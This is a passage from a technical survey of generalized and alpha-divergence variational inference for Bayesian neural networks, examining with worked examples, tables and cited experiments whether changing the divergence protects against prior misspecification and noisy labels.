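The equations for the Gaussian mean also give an exact test of the rule. The posterior mean is closer to the data than the KL mean whenever σα² is larger than σ₀². For α above 1 this always happens, because the equation for s² then forces q to be narrower than the prior. For α between 0 and 1 it happens only if q ends up wider than the prior. Setting s = σ₀ in that equation shows when:

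α below 1 brings the mean closer to the data than KL does exactly when the KL mean is more than 1/√(1−α) standard errors from the sample average.

At α = 0.5 the threshold is 1.41 standard errors. The standard error here is 0.1, so the KL mean is 0.5 standard errors away under the broad prior, N(5, 1), and 45 away under the tight one, N(5, 0.001). If the sample average stays at 0, α = 0.5 helps only up to 10 observations under the broad prior, but up to about 12.5 million under the tight one.

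So the recommendation suits a prior that is confident, wrong and strong enough to override the data, but not a vague prior that the data mostly override, because a low α strengthens the vague prior. The linear-regression experiments of Knoblauch and colleagues are consistent with this. When they moved the prior further from the data, posteriors with α below 1 changed less than the KL posterior. When the prior was good, those posteriors were more cautious than the KL posterior.

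### Why more data do not remove the bias from wrong labels

Wrong labels enter the objective through the loss. Dividing the objective by n leaves

E_q[average loss] + D(q‖π)/n.

For any fixed q, the average loss converges to its expected value as data accumulate, and the prior term goes to zero. The limit is therefore the expected loss, which does not depend on D.

Knoblauch (2019), in *Frequentist Consistency of Generalized Variational Inference*, proves this. He first replaces the average loss with its expected value and shows that the minimisers of this simplified objective concentrate at θ*, the parameter value with the lowest expected loss. He then shows that the real posterior comes arbitrarily close to minimising the simplified objective. The result holds even if no parameter value makes the model correct. It doesn't give a rate of convergence, but his simulations indicate that the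 rate depends on D.

Knoblauch and colleagues' version of the theorem for mean-field normal posteriors assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, that the prior has a finite expected loss, and that D(q‖π) is finite for every q in the family. With a Gaussian prior, D_AR meets the last condition for α between 0 and 1, but not for α above 1, because the divergence is then infinite when q is too wide. This limits what the theorem covers more than it poses a practical danger, because the posterior narrows as data accumulate.

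When labels are noisy, the expected loss is an average over the recorded labels, so θ* is the parameter value that best predicts those labels, including the wrong ones. In the earlier logistic-regression example, where the true θ is 1, suppose the inputs are 1 and −1. At x = 1, 73% of examples belong to class 1. If symmetric noise flips 20% of all labels, 64% of the recorded labels there are class 1, so θ* is log(0.64/0.36) = 0.57.

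With the prior N(0, 1) and 1,000 examples whose recorded frequencies match these probabilities, the posterior mean rounds to 0.57 under KL and for α = 0.5 and α = 2.5. Under KL, the true value is more than six posterior standard deviations from that mean. More data only narrow the posterior around 0.57.

In this example the model still predicts the right class, and only its confidence is wrong. Class-dependent noise can also change the prediction. If 40% of class-1 examples are labeled 0 and no class-0 examples are mislabeled, class 1 makes up 44% of the recorded labels at x = 1. A model flexible enough to learn that frequency predicts class 0, whichever divergence is used between the posterior and the prior.

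The theorem that robustness to a wrong model requires a new loss also rests on the fact that θ* depends on the loss alone. In the proof, Knoblauch and colleagues call one method more robust than another only if it gives a better θ* when the model's assumptions fail and the same θ* when they hold. The theorem then follows almost directly from this definition. But the definition assumes unlimited data, so it does not settle whether D affects how many false labels a large network memorises from a small dataset.

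### Convergence rates and bounded divergences

Mildner and colleagues proved the first convergence rates for GVI posteriors in 2025. Their main assumption is that the divergence is bounded, meaning that D(q‖π) never exceeds some number M for any posterior in the family and any prior under consideration. They write the objective as the total loss plus D(q‖π)/β, where β is a learning rate, and show that the posterior's expected average loss is at most

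M/(nβ)

above the lowest value any member of the family achieves. The proof compares the posterior with a distribution that minimises the expected loss. That distribution pays a penalty of at most M/β, and the posterior, which minimises the whole objective, cannot do worse overall.

To turn this bound into a rate, they consider the parameter values whose long-run loss is within εₙ of the minimum. The posterior probability of this set tends to 1 even if εₙ shrinks to zero, as long as it shrinks more slowly than 1/n. This requires several conditions besides the bound on D:

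- The average loss converges at each parameter value as data accumulate.
- Outside the set, the average loss on the data exceeds its minimum by at least an amount proportional to εₙ.
- The family contains distributions concentrated as tightly as desired around any single parameter value.
- The loss is bounded below and grows without limit as the parameters go to infinity.

The last condition is a problem for neural networks. In a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. Some weights can therefore go to infinity without changing the loss. Mildner and colleagues can drop the condition if the parameters stay in a closed, bounded region.

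In return, the result holds for any prior, including priors that rule out the best parameter values. The example is a problem Persi Diaconis and David Freedman studied in 1986, that of estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution of unknown shape. With their prior and certain error distributions, the exact Bayesian posterior keeps oscillating between two wrong values, however much data arrives. A GVI posterior with log loss and a bounded divergence converges to the true centre.

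Mildner and colleagues name three bounded divergences: total variation (the largest difference between the probabilities that q and π give to any event), Hellinger and Le Cam. The alpha-Rényi divergence has no upper limit. Restricting the family to posteriors with D_AR below some fixed number would satisfy the bound but exclude the very narrow distributions that the theorem also needs.

The α-divergence qualifies for α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, where M = 4, it equals four times the squared Hellinger distance.

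For unbounded divergences, Mildner and colleagues prove convergence without a rate. Their proof requires the family to contain a sequence of distributions whose average loss approaches the minimum while their divergence from the prior grows more slowly than n. With a fixed number of parameters and a Gaussian prior, D_AR meets this condition for α both above and below 1. Normal distributions with variance 1/n form such a sequence, since each parameter then adds only about log(n)/(2α) to the divergence. A general rate remains an open problem, but the equations give one for the Gaussian mean. Once n is large enough, the error in the mean is about 5/(αnσ₀²) and the variance is about 1/(αn).

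A bounded divergence is a poor choice against label noise when the network can memorise its training set. With total variation, M is 1, so at β = 1 the total log loss is at most 1 above its minimum, which is zero or close to it if the network can fit every recorded label. Giving just two recorded labels a probability of 0.5 would add 1.39 to the loss, so the posterior has to memorise practically every false label, however large the dataset is.

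Mildner and colleagues suggest multiplying the total variation penalty by M√n to keep the posterior from concentrating too tightly around the data. With M = 1 and 10,000 examples, the maximum penalty rises from 1 to 100, which is enough to leave about 20 false labels at a probability of 0.01 each.

### Networks with many weights and little data

The argument from unlimited data assumes that the model stays fixed while the dataset grows, but Bayesian neural networks often have more weights than training examples. In the mean-field family, the divergence is a sum over the weights, so the prior term can be as large as the loss, and the choice of D then affects what the network learns.

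Suppose the network gives a false label a probability of 0.01, which adds 4.6 to the log loss. Memorising the label would remove nearly all of that loss but increase KL(q‖π) by 3. Ordinary VI memorises it, because 3 is less than 4.6. If q is much narrower than the prior, D_AR is about KL/α plus a constant, so memorising the label increases D_AR by about 6 at α = 0.5 and 1.2 at α = 2.5. The network therefore doesn't memorise the label at α = 0.5, but at α = 2.5 it does so more readily than under KL.

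A correct label on an unusual image may have the same probability as a false label, 0.01, and learning it may increase the divergence from the prior by the same amount, 3. The divergence does not distinguish between the two labels, so a lower α reduces the memorisation of false labels only by also reducing what the network learns from rare examples.

Knoblauch and colleagues tested D_AR as the prior term on regression problems from the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets. Each network had one layer of 50 ReLUs, with independent normal distributions for the prior and q. For each of 50 random splits, they trained for 500 epochs on 90% of the data and tested on the other 10%. For the Boston housing data, the network had about 750 weights and was trained on 455 examples.

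Settings of α above 1 improved on standard VI in both NLL and root mean square error. The worst setting tested was α = 0.5. As α increased, the gains levelled off and then reversed, which the paper attributes to posteriors that had become too narrow.

These results contradict the recommendation to use α below 1 for bad priors, and the default prior on network weights is the paper's main example of a bad prior. Knoblauch and colleagues attribute the improvement to α above 1 reducing the influence of the poor prior. That fits the Gaussian example with the broad prior, where α = 2.5 gave the data more weight and moved the mean closer to them. The default prior is vague and badly structured rather than concentrated on one wrong value.

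The experiments had no added errors in the targets, so they are not evidence for using α above 1 with noisy labels. A setting that gives more weight to the data also gives more weight to its errors. The benefit also depends on the prior. In deep Gaussian processes, which stack several layers of random functions and tune the prior during training, Knoblauch and colleagues found that changing D helped less than in neural networks.

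Lone, De and Nayek (2024), in *α-VI DeepONet*, also use D_AR with a default Gaussian prior, in networks that learn to solve differential equations. Their concern is again the prior. On problems such as a pendulum and the spread of a substance in a moving fluid, they report lower squared error and better NLL than with KL. They recommend tuning α for each problem, which gives it some advantage over KL, one fixed setting in the same family.

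*Uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for robust diabetic retinopathy classification* (Jaskari, Sahlsten and colleagues, 2022) compared GVI at α = 0.5 with ordinary mean-field VI and other methods. The networks classified retinal photographs by whether the patient's eye disease was serious enough for referral. The training images came from EyePACS, a US dataset, or from KSSHP, the records of a Finnish health district. The test sets also included Messidor-2 from France and APTOS from India.

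The measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the network ranks a random patient who needs referral above a random patient who does not. The table gives AUC as a percentage, first for all patients and then without the 50% of cases where the network's predictions were least certain. Those cases would go to a doctor.

| Trained on | Tested on | VI, all cases | GVI, all cases | VI, surest half | GVI, surest half |
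|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS | EyePACS | 94.8 | 94.9 | 97.6 | 98.2 |
| EyePACS | KSSHP | 93.4 | 92.4 | 96.8 | 97.4 |
| EyePACS | Messidor-2 | 96.7 | 96.0 | 99.4 | 99.0 |
| EyePACS | APTOS | 95.6 | 95.2 | 85.2 | 82.3 |
| KSSHP | EyePACS | 86.2 | 87.0 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| KSSHP | KSSHP | 96.6 | 96.5 | 96.9 | 97.4 |
| KSSHP | Messidor-2 | 92.4 | 95.3 | 97.9 | 99.1 |
| KSSHP | APTOS | 78.0 | 91.5 | 71.0 | 89.8 |

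When all cases are included, GVI is ahead in four comparisons and behind in four, and most of the differences are about one point or less. Discarding the more uncertain half of the cases helps both methods on most test sets but makes both worse on APTOS, so neither gives a reliable measure of uncertainty there. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so a network can score well even if its probabilities are badly calibrated. The study also did not add label errors.

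The one large difference, 13.5 points on APTOS after training on KSSHP, is probably not an effect of the divergence. Jaskari and colleagues also trained ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, and on the same test the ordinary VI ensemble scored 93.4 and the GVI ensemble 92.7. Their error margins come from resampling the test images, so they do not include variation between training runs.

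## Alpha between the approximate and the target posterior

Li and Turner's form of discrepancy VI replaces the KL(q‖p) of ordinary VI with Rényi's divergence D_α(q‖p), where p is the exact posterior p(θ|D). Tractable variational families rarely contain p, so every available q usually differs from p, and α determines which differences the divergence penalizes most. If the family did contain p, both methods would return it and α would make no difference.

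The examples below follow Li and Turner's convention, in which the best q approaches the minimiser of KL(q‖p) as α → 1 and the minimiser of KL(p‖q) as α → 0.

### The variational Rényi bound

Nobody can compute D_α(q‖p) directly for a neural network, because p contains the unknown total Z of prior times likelihood. Li and Turner remove Z by subtracting the divergence from log Z:

L_α(q) = log Z − D_α(q‖p) = 1/(1−α) · log E_q[(π(θ) Πᵢ p(yᵢ|xᵢ,θ) / q(θ))^(1−α)].

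If we write p as the prior times the likelihood, divided by Z, a power of Z appears inside the average. This factor comes out of the logarithm as log Z and cancels. Since log Z does not depend on q, maximising L_α is the same as minimising D_α. Li and Turner call L_α the variational Rényi bound, because it never exceeds log Z when α is positive.

As α → 1, the bound approaches the ordinary VI objective with its sign reversed. The bound rises as α falls, and at α = 0 it equals log Z for every q that covers the posterior, so it cannot be used to choose among them. In the earlier example with two parameter values and one flipped label at x = 2, setting q equal to the prior gives a bound of −1.41 as α → 1, −1.28 at α = 0.5 and −1.17 at α = 0.

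To estimate the bound, one draws K samples of θ from q, averages the powers and takes the logarithm. As with estimates of D_AR, the logarithm introduces bias, and for α below 1 the estimate is too low on average. In the example at α = 0.5, its expected value is −1.41 with one sample and −1.35 with two, and it rises towards −1.28 as K grows. Li and Turner conjecture that sampling makes the method behave as if α were closer to 1 than the value set, and suggest setting α further from 1 than the value wanted.

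During training, the gradient weights each sample in proportion to the ratio of prior times likelihood to q, raised to the power 1−α. All samples count equally at α = 1, but at α = 0.5 a sample whose ratio is 100 times another's counts ten times as much. High ratios occur where q underestimates the posterior, so these samples pull q towards the regions it has missed. The weights can become very uneven. When Li and Turner trained a generative model of face images, the largest of 50 weights made up more than 75% of the total.

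### A correlated posterior

The standard example is a Gaussian posterior over two parameters, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9. The data have determined θ₁ − θ₂ well (its variance is 0.2) and θ₁ + θ₂ poorly (its variance is 3.8). Under a mean-field Gaussian with variance v for each parameter, the sum and the difference both have variance 2v.

Up to constants, KL(q‖p) is v/0.19 − log v, which is smallest at v = 0.19. KL(p‖q) is 1/v + log v, which is smallest at v = 1. Li and Turner derive the solution for other values of α. With correlation r, it is

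v = (1−r²)/ρ, with ρ = [2α − 1 + √(1 − 4α(1−α)r²)] / (2α).

| α | Variance of each parameter under q | Variance of both θ₁ + θ₂ and θ₁ − θ₂ under q |
|---|---|---|
| → 0, minimising KL(p‖q) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| → 1, minimising KL(q‖p) | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| → ∞ | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Ordinary VI gives θ₁ a variance of 0.19, which is the variance it would have if θ₂ were known. Discrepancy VI is meant to correct this overconfidence, and lowering α does correct it for each parameter taken alone. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* proves that when a factorised Gaussian is fitted to a Gaussian target, ranking divergences by the variance they produce always gives the same order. Its two-dimensional test showed this order at every strength of correlation.

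The family still can't represent the correlation. In the limit α → 0, q has the right variance for each parameter, but about half the right variance for their sum and ten times the right variance for their difference. Predictions that depend on the sum therefore stay overconfident, and those that depend on the difference become badly underconfident.

### A posterior with two peaks

Suppose a single parameter has a posterior p that is an equal mixture of N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), and q is a single Gaussian. q can cover one peak, as N(3, 1) does, or both. The exact minimiser of KL(p‖q) is N(0, 10), which has the same mean and variance as p.

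| q | KL(q‖p) | D_α(q‖p) at α = 0.5 | KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(3, 1), on one peak | 0.69 | 0.68 | 8.3 |
| N(0, 10), over both | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

Ordinary VI therefore fits one peak, and minimizing KL(p‖q) covers both. At α = 0.5, the better fit depends on the distance between the peaks. If they move out to −6 and 6, the order reverses, and the Gaussian on one peak has a lower divergence (0.69) than the one matching the posterior's mean and variance (0.92).

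Covering both peaks puts too much mass between them. N(0, 10) is densest at θ = 0, where its density is 28 times the posterior's. Li and Turner warn that methods which cover all the mass can go badly wrong when peaks are far apart. The warning applies to neural networks, because renumbering the hidden units changes the weights but not the predictions. The posterior therefore has a peak for every numbering, and a network with weights halfway between two peaks usually makes different predictions. For such peaks, it is sensible to approximate only one.

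A richer family of approximations removes the dilemma. Daudel and colleagues let q be a mixture of many simple distributions and optimise the mixing weights, which makes the problem convex. But entropic mirror descent, an established algorithm for such problems, failed in their experiments as the dimension grew, and they propose a different update.

### Flipped labels move the target

In both examples, p was the distribution worth approximating. It no longer is when labels are wrong, because the false labels enter p through the likelihood. Since p doesn't depend on α, the target is the same corrupted posterior for every α.

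Li and Turner's solution for the Gaussian posterior centres q at the posterior mean for every α, so a smaller α widens q but does not correct a shift in the mean caused by wrong labels. In the correlated example, if wrong labels have shifted the mean of each parameter by 3 from its true value, the true value is 6.9 of q's standard deviations from the centre as α → 1, 4.5 at α = 0.5 and 3 as α → 0.

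The same thing happens to predictions. Let the two parameters be the weights of a logistic regression, and suppose that wrong labels have put the posterior mean at (1, 1). An input of (1, 1) has true class 0, but its log-odds for class 1 have mean 2. Averaging over q gives class 1 a predicted probability of 87% at α → 1 and 82% at α → 0, so the NLL on this example falls from 2.0 to 1.7. The exact posterior would give 78% and an NLL of 1.5.

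All three predict the wrong class. A Gaussian is symmetric, so the averaged probability is above one half exactly when the mean log-odds are positive, and α does not affect the mean. In this setting, discrepancy VI can change calibration but not accuracy.

α has more influence when the posterior has several peaks, because the centre of q then depends on α. Minimising KL(p‖q) makes q cover peaks in proportion to their mass, which the labels determine, so a wrong label can leave the true peak almost uncovered. Suppose the peak at 3 is the true one, both peaks start with equal mass, and one flipped label cuts the odds in favour of the true peak by a factor of 11,000, as the flip at x = 10 did in the first logistic-regression example. The Gaussian that minimises KL(p‖q) then has mean −2.9995 and variance 1.003, so it covers the true peak almost as poorly as ordinary VI would.

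### Is ordinary VI already the best choice?

Knoblauch and colleagues argue that discrepancy VI is not the right way to approximate p. They prove that, for a fixed family, ordinary VI gives the optimal posterior relative to the Bayesian objective, expected log loss plus KL(q‖π), because it minimises this objective over the family. Any method that returns a different q is therefore suboptimal, and they call it "irrational" for someone who wants to minimise that objective to use such a method.

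Ordinary VI is mathematically the best choice for minimizing this objective. In the correlated example, its solution exceeds the objective's lowest possible value by 0.83, compared with 1.29 at α = 0.5 and 3.43 at α → 0. But the α → 0 solution is the one that gets each parameter's variance exactly right. Whether ordinary VI is best for a user therefore depends on whether they want a low value of this objective.

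Knoblauch and colleagues say that anyone who accepts the exact posterior has already accepted the Bayesian objective. They anticipate the objection that the posterior p does not single out one objective, because p also minimises D(q‖p) for any divergence D. They reply that such objectives are tautological because they presuppose the posterior without explaining why one would want it, whereas the Bayesian objective derives it from a loss and a prior.

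That answer explains where p comes from, but not how to rank the alternatives when p is unattainable. Two objectives with the same optimum can rank the other distributions differently. A statistician who accepts p because it follows from the rules of probability, and who needs accurate variances, need not measure the error of an approximation q by KL(q‖p).

Comparing values of α also assumes a fixed approximating family. If the family is rich enough to come close to p, every α gives nearly the same q, and the choice matters little in practice. With a mean-field family, enlarging the family may help more than changing α, where computation allows, since no α in the correlated example recovered both the sum and the difference.

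Knoblauch and colleagues themselves say that another method can give more desirable results than ordinary VI when the objective does not describe the posterior the user wants, or when no member of the variational family comes near p. They say that virtually all discrepancy methods address the second problem by keeping a q with one peak from concentrating too tightly around the best-fitting parameters, and that this is why such methods often beat ordinary VI with mean-field posteriors.

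A Bayesian neural network trained on wrong labels has both a poor variational family and the wrong objective. The poor family is a reason to try another α, and a wider q may well be better calibrated. The wrong objective is more serious, because log loss favors parameters that predict the false labels. Discrepancy VI can offset this only if the extra width happens to suit the amount of noise. Knoblauch and colleagues conclude that one should design the objective explicitly, which for label noise means changing the loss.

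### What changing α did in experiments

Li and Turner trained Bayesian networks with one hidden layer on regression data from the UCI repository, using mean-field Gaussians and five settings of α from −∞ to +∞. Settings that favour a single peak tended to give lower prediction error, and settings that cover more of the posterior gave better log-likelihood and calibration. Ordinary VI had worse log-likelihood on most datasets, and α = 0.5 did well on both measures. The best setting varied between datasets, and they expect it to vary with the number of observations too, because the shape of the posterior changes.

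To train on small batches, they replaced the exact bound with an approximation related to black-box alpha, which applies α to each example separately.

*Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* brought the idea to dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, so that each random pattern acts as a sample from q. Its objective also applies α example by example, with ordinary VI at α → 0 and a score for the averaged prediction at α = 1. On UCI regression, α of 0.5 or 1 improved the log-likelihood considerably over ordinary VI and left prediction error about the same. The results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, depended on the network:

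- In a fully connected network with two layers of 100 units, α = 0.5 gave the best accuracy and matched α = 1 on log-likelihood. Ordinary VI was worse on both.
- In a convolutional network, ordinary VI did better than α = 1 and about as well as α = 0.5.

At α = 1, a larger fully connected network reached 98.8% accuracy sooner when trained with one sample, which amounts to ordinary VI, than with 10 or 100. The extra samples did not raise the final accuracy.

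Mazoure and Islam (2017), in *Alpha-Divergences in Variational Dropout*, also used MNIST and reported that a related form of dropout worked best as the α-divergence approached KL. They changed the divergence between q and the prior, so their result is about a different α and doesn't contradict the one above.

Hortúa, Malago and Volpi (2020) give the clearest example of a trade-off between accuracy and NLL in *Reliable Uncertainties for Bayesian Neural Networks using Alpha-divergences*. They trained a convolutional network to recover three physical parameters from 50,000 simulated maps of the cosmic microwave background. They used the same per-example objective as the first dropout study and tried α from −2 to 3. Negative values gave the most accurate predictions, while NLL was best near α = 1.

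No value of α used during training produced a calibrated network. Large values reduced the miscalibration, but values that were too large made training numerically unstable. Training with ordinary VI first and then adjusting the result worked, for example by retraining only the last layer with α between about 1 and 1.5. This also takes much less compute, because another α can be tried without retraining the whole network.

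None of these studies corrupted its training data. The cosmology result is also harder to apply with noisy labels, because adjusting a trained network requires labels. If those labels are as noisy as the training set, even a perfect adjustment calibrates the network to the noisy labels and not to the true classes.

Newer work has not produced a generally better α. Bsila, Tang and Wang (2025), in *Rényi's α-divergence variational Bayes for spike-and-slab high-dimensional linear regression*, studied regressions with far more variables than observations, where most coefficients are zero. Their two methods performed about as well as established Bayesian ones, and the useful α depended on how many coefficients were nonzero. Optimisation was harder than with KL because the logarithm is outside the average, so the objective no longer splits into simple terms. For their main algorithm, they had to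 approximate the average with a second-order expansion.

### Many dimensions

In large models, the algorithms may not minimise the chosen divergence at all. Geffner and Domke (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Unbiased Alpha Divergence Minimization*, studied gradient estimates that are correct on average, unlike those of the sampled Rényi bound. They measured the signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the true gradient divided by the average squared length of its estimate.

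When q and p both treat the parameters as independent, the ratio for KL(q‖p) is the same in any number of dimensions. For any other α, each additional dimension in which q and p differ multiplies the ratio by a number below 1. If p is a standard Gaussian and q is twice as wide in every dimension, that number is 0.84 at α = 0.6. The ratio is then 29% of its one-dimensional value in 8 dimensions, 0.4% in 32, and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ times that value in 128.

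Geffner and Domke tested this problem on a Gaussian target with independent coordinates, which is about the easiest target there is, starting from a q twice as wide. Ordinary VI converged in about 30 steps regardless of dimension. In 128 dimensions, every other α they tried made almost no progress in 1,000 steps, even with 10,000 samples per step. The small Boston housing network has about 750 weights, so its posterior has many more dimensions than this.

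Methods that use biased estimates, such as those from the sampled Rényi bound, do not always minimise the intended objective. In separate experiments, Geffner and Domke found that biased methods in high dimensions often ended up minimising KL(q‖p) whatever the value of α. In theory, more samples reduce the bias. According to *Stepwise Variational Inference with Vine Copulas* (2026), the expected value of the sampled objective approaches the exact bound at a rate of one over the number of samples. The variance term disappears as α → 1, but in that limit the method becomes ordinary VI, with the narrow q that the user wanted to avoid.

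*Alpha-divergence Variational Inference Meets Importance Weighted Auto-Encoders* (2022) finds that in high dimensions the weights collapse onto a few samples. It predicts that observing the theoretical rate would then take an impractical number of samples for any α in [0, 1). So when a large network gives the same results at α = 0.5 as under ordinary VI, the divergence may make no difference, or the optimiser may have minimised KL(q‖p) both times.

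## Alpha inside the data-fit term

Li and Turner's bound raises the product of all the likelihoods to a power. The loss of Cordero-Encinar and colleagues applies the power to each example separately, which gives the objective

F_α(q) = Σᵢ −(1/α) log E_q[p(yᵢ|xᵢ,θ)^α] + λ KL(q‖π), with 0 < α ≤ 1,

where λ is the weight of the prior term. Here α changes the score of each label, so it can change the effect of a false label directly.

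Suppose q consists of two equally weighted members, each a complete setting of the network's weights, and one training label is flipped. The first member has learned the clean pattern and gives the flipped label a probability of 0.01, while the second gives it 0.9. As α → 0, which is ordinary VI, the loss on this example is the average of the two log losses, 4.61 and 0.11, or 2.36. At α = 1, where only the averaged prediction counts, the loss is −log 0.455 = 0.79. At α = 0.5, it is 1.29.

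### From approximating the posterior to replacing it

The per-example form began as a way to approximate the exact posterior. Hernández-Lobato, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Black-Box α-Divergence Minimization*, started from power expectation propagation, an algorithm that replaces each example's likelihood with a simple factor and adjusts the factors by minimising α-divergences. Storing one factor per example takes too much memory for large datasets, so their method, black-box alpha, uses a single shared factor f. With N examples, q is then proportional to π f^N, and the data term is

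−(1/α) Σᵢ log E_q[(p(yᵢ|xᵢ,θ)/f(θ))^α].

*Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* removes f by rewriting the objective in terms of a distribution close to q. The prior term becomes a Rényi divergence of order N/(N−α), and the data term becomes that of F_α. With N = 1,000 examples and α = 0.5, the order is 1.0005, so the divergence is almost exactly KL and the objective becomes F_α with λ = 1.

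Hernández-Lobato and colleagues found that the best α depended on the task. They trained a network on 50,000 molecules to predict how efficiently each would convert sunlight into electricity. The average error was 1.08 at α = 0.5, compared with 1.14 for ordinary VI and 1.28 at α = 1, and α = 0.5 also had the best log-likelihood. On MNIST, ordinary VI had a test error of 1.36%, compared with 1.44% at α = 0.5 and 1.51% at α = 1. The lowest error, 1.33%, came from α = −1, which gives extra weight to the members that fit an example worst. They did not add errors to the training labels.

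McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, arrived at the α = 1 objective with the different aim of replacing the exact posterior, because it concentrates on a single best parameter value as data accumulate, even when no single value predicts well. A predictively oriented posterior minimises a score of the averaged prediction plus a KL penalty. The score can be log loss or another proper scoring rule, meaning one that the true distribution minimises on average.

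Their main theorem compares this posterior with one that scores each parameter value separately. If some average of models predicts better than the best single model, the predictively oriented posterior predicts strictly better than the other once there is enough data. If some average reproduces the data-generating process exactly, which they call convex recovery, the predictively oriented posterior's predictions converge to that process. The theorem requires the total weight of the data to grow roughly as √n instead of n, so 10,000 examples count as about 100.

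One of the paper's examples resembles label noise. The inputs fill a square. The label is always 0 in the top-left quadrant, always 1 in the bottom-right, and equally likely to be 0 or 1 in the other two. A logistic regression model has only one straight boundary. With 1,000 examples, the ordinary posterior concentrated on one such boundary and made overconfident predictions in the quadrants with random labels. The predictively oriented posterior stayed spread over several boundaries. For example, a vertical and a horizontal boundary agree where the label is certain and disagree where it is random, so their average prediction is about 50% in the random quadrants.

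If the true labels in those quadrants are random, 50% is the right answer. If every input has a definite class and the annotators were guessing, 50% matches the recorded labels but gives no information about the true ones. The theorem guarantees convergence to the process that produced the training labels, including any labeling errors.

McLatchie and colleagues expect the choice of score to matter under Huber contamination. Based on earlier work on parameter estimation, they suggest that an outlier-robust score, such as the squared maximum mean discrepancy, would nearly recover the clean mixture, while log loss would behave completely differently. They leave the question open. The per-example objectives with α use log loss.

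Predictively oriented posteriors are also hard to compute, because the weight of each parameter value depends on the whole distribution. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) approximates the posterior with m jointly sampled parameter settings, so standard sampling algorithms can be used. The KL divergence from this approximation to the exact solution shrinks in proportion to 1/m. *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2026) extends the objective to models with a prior over functions.

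To minimise F_α for values of α below 1 as well, Cordero-Encinar and colleagues represent q by M members and train them together.

### How the members share a label

For M equally weighted members, write pⱼ for the probability that member j gives to the recorded label. The loss is

ℓ = −(1/α) log[(1/M) Σⱼ pⱼ^α].

Only one term of the sum depends on the parameters of member i. Its derivative is α pᵢ^α ∇log pᵢ, so

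∇ᵢ ℓ = −(pᵢ^α / Σⱼ pⱼ^α) ∇log pᵢ.

This is the ordinary log-loss gradient times the member's share of the label, and the shares add up to 1. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues call these weights responsibilities. In part of their paper they use pᵢ^α divided by the mean of pⱼ^α, which is M times the share, so the weights average 1. At α = 0.5, the two members in the example have shares of 0.10 and 0.90, or weights of 0.19 and 1.81 with the second scaling.

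With two classes, the gradient of log p with respect to a member's log-odds is 1 − p. Multiplying this gradient by the member's share gives the flipped label's push on that member.

| α | Share of the clean member (p = 0.01) | Share of the other member (p = 0.9) | Push on the clean member | Push on the other member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| → 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.094 | 0.090 |
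| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.011 | 0.099 |

Under ordinary VI, the flipped label has the largest effect on the member that has learned the clean pattern. At α = 1 that effect is about 45 times weaker, and most of the remaining effect is on the member that already fits the flipped label.

A member's share is at most e^(−αΔ), where Δ is its log loss minus the lowest log loss in the ensemble. In the example, Δ is 4.5 and the bound at α = 0.5 is 0.105, close to the actual share of 0.095. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues conclude that an ensemble can confine inconsistent or poisoned examples to a few members.

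For language models, the appropriate α also depends on the length of the response. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences per token compound. If one member's log-probability is 0.1 higher per token, then over 100 tokens its probability is about 22,000 (e^10) times as high. At α = 1 that member's share of the example is nearly 1, while at α = 0.1 the two members' shares are 0.73 and 0.27.

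### When the objective favours disagreement

This protection requires members that disagree. Whether training favours disagreement depends on α and on how the model is wrong.

Let q have mean θ and a small variance s², and let L be the log loss on one example, with slope L′ and curvature L″ at θ. Expanding p^α = e^(−αL) to second order gives

E_q[e^(−αL)] ≈ e^(−αL) · (1 + (s²/2)(α²L′² − αL″)).

Taking the logarithm and dividing by −α leaves L + (s²/2)(L″ − αL′²). Averaged over the data, the effect of the spread is therefore

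(s²/2)(V − αJ),

where V is the average curvature and J the average squared slope. Spreading q out lowers the expected loss if α is greater than V/J. With several parameters, V and J are matrices and the critical α is the smallest ratio of curvature to squared slope in any direction. If the model is correct, V equals J at the true value, so spread does not help to this order for any α up to 1.

Cordero-Encinar and colleagues work this out for a regression in which part of the data is contaminated. The input x is uniform between −1 and 1. The model predicts y = θ₁x + θ₂ max(x, 0) with noise of fixed variance σ², so it can have a different slope on each side of zero. The clean slope is β everywhere, but for positive x a fraction ε of the observations follow the slope β + a. The critical value is

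α = 5σ² / (5σ² + 3ε(1−ε)a²).

With 20% contamination and σ = 0.5, this is 0.39 for a = 2 and 0.72 for a = 1, so milder contamination requires a larger α. The favoured direction of spread is θ₂, which affects predictions only for positive x, so the ensemble becomes less certain only where the data are contaminated.

Its average prediction is still wrong for positive x, where the best mean slope for every α is β + εa, which is 0.4 too high when a = 2. The spread shows the uncertainty but does not correct this bias.

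Symmetric label noise can produce much less spread. Suppose the inputs in the earlier logistic regression with 20% symmetric noise are instead 1 and 5, equally often. The recorded label is still class 1 in 64% of cases at x = 1, and in 80% at x = 5. The best single value, θ = 0.29, predicts 57% and 81%. At that value V/J is 0.95, so a small spread helps only if α exceeds 0.95. At α = 0.8, a single value is still optimal with unlimited data.

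At α = 1, the ensemble can match the recorded labels exactly. Putting weight 0.8 on θ = 1 and 0.2 on θ = −1 gives class 1 probabilities of 64% and 80%, because reversing the sign of θ swaps the two classes. The recorded labels do not determine these groups, since weights of 0.6 on θ = 1 and 0.4 on θ = 0 give the same predictions at every input. The smaller group therefore cannot be assumed to represent the label errors and discarded. Both ensembles are also underconfident about the clean labels, which are class 1 in 73% and 99% of cases.

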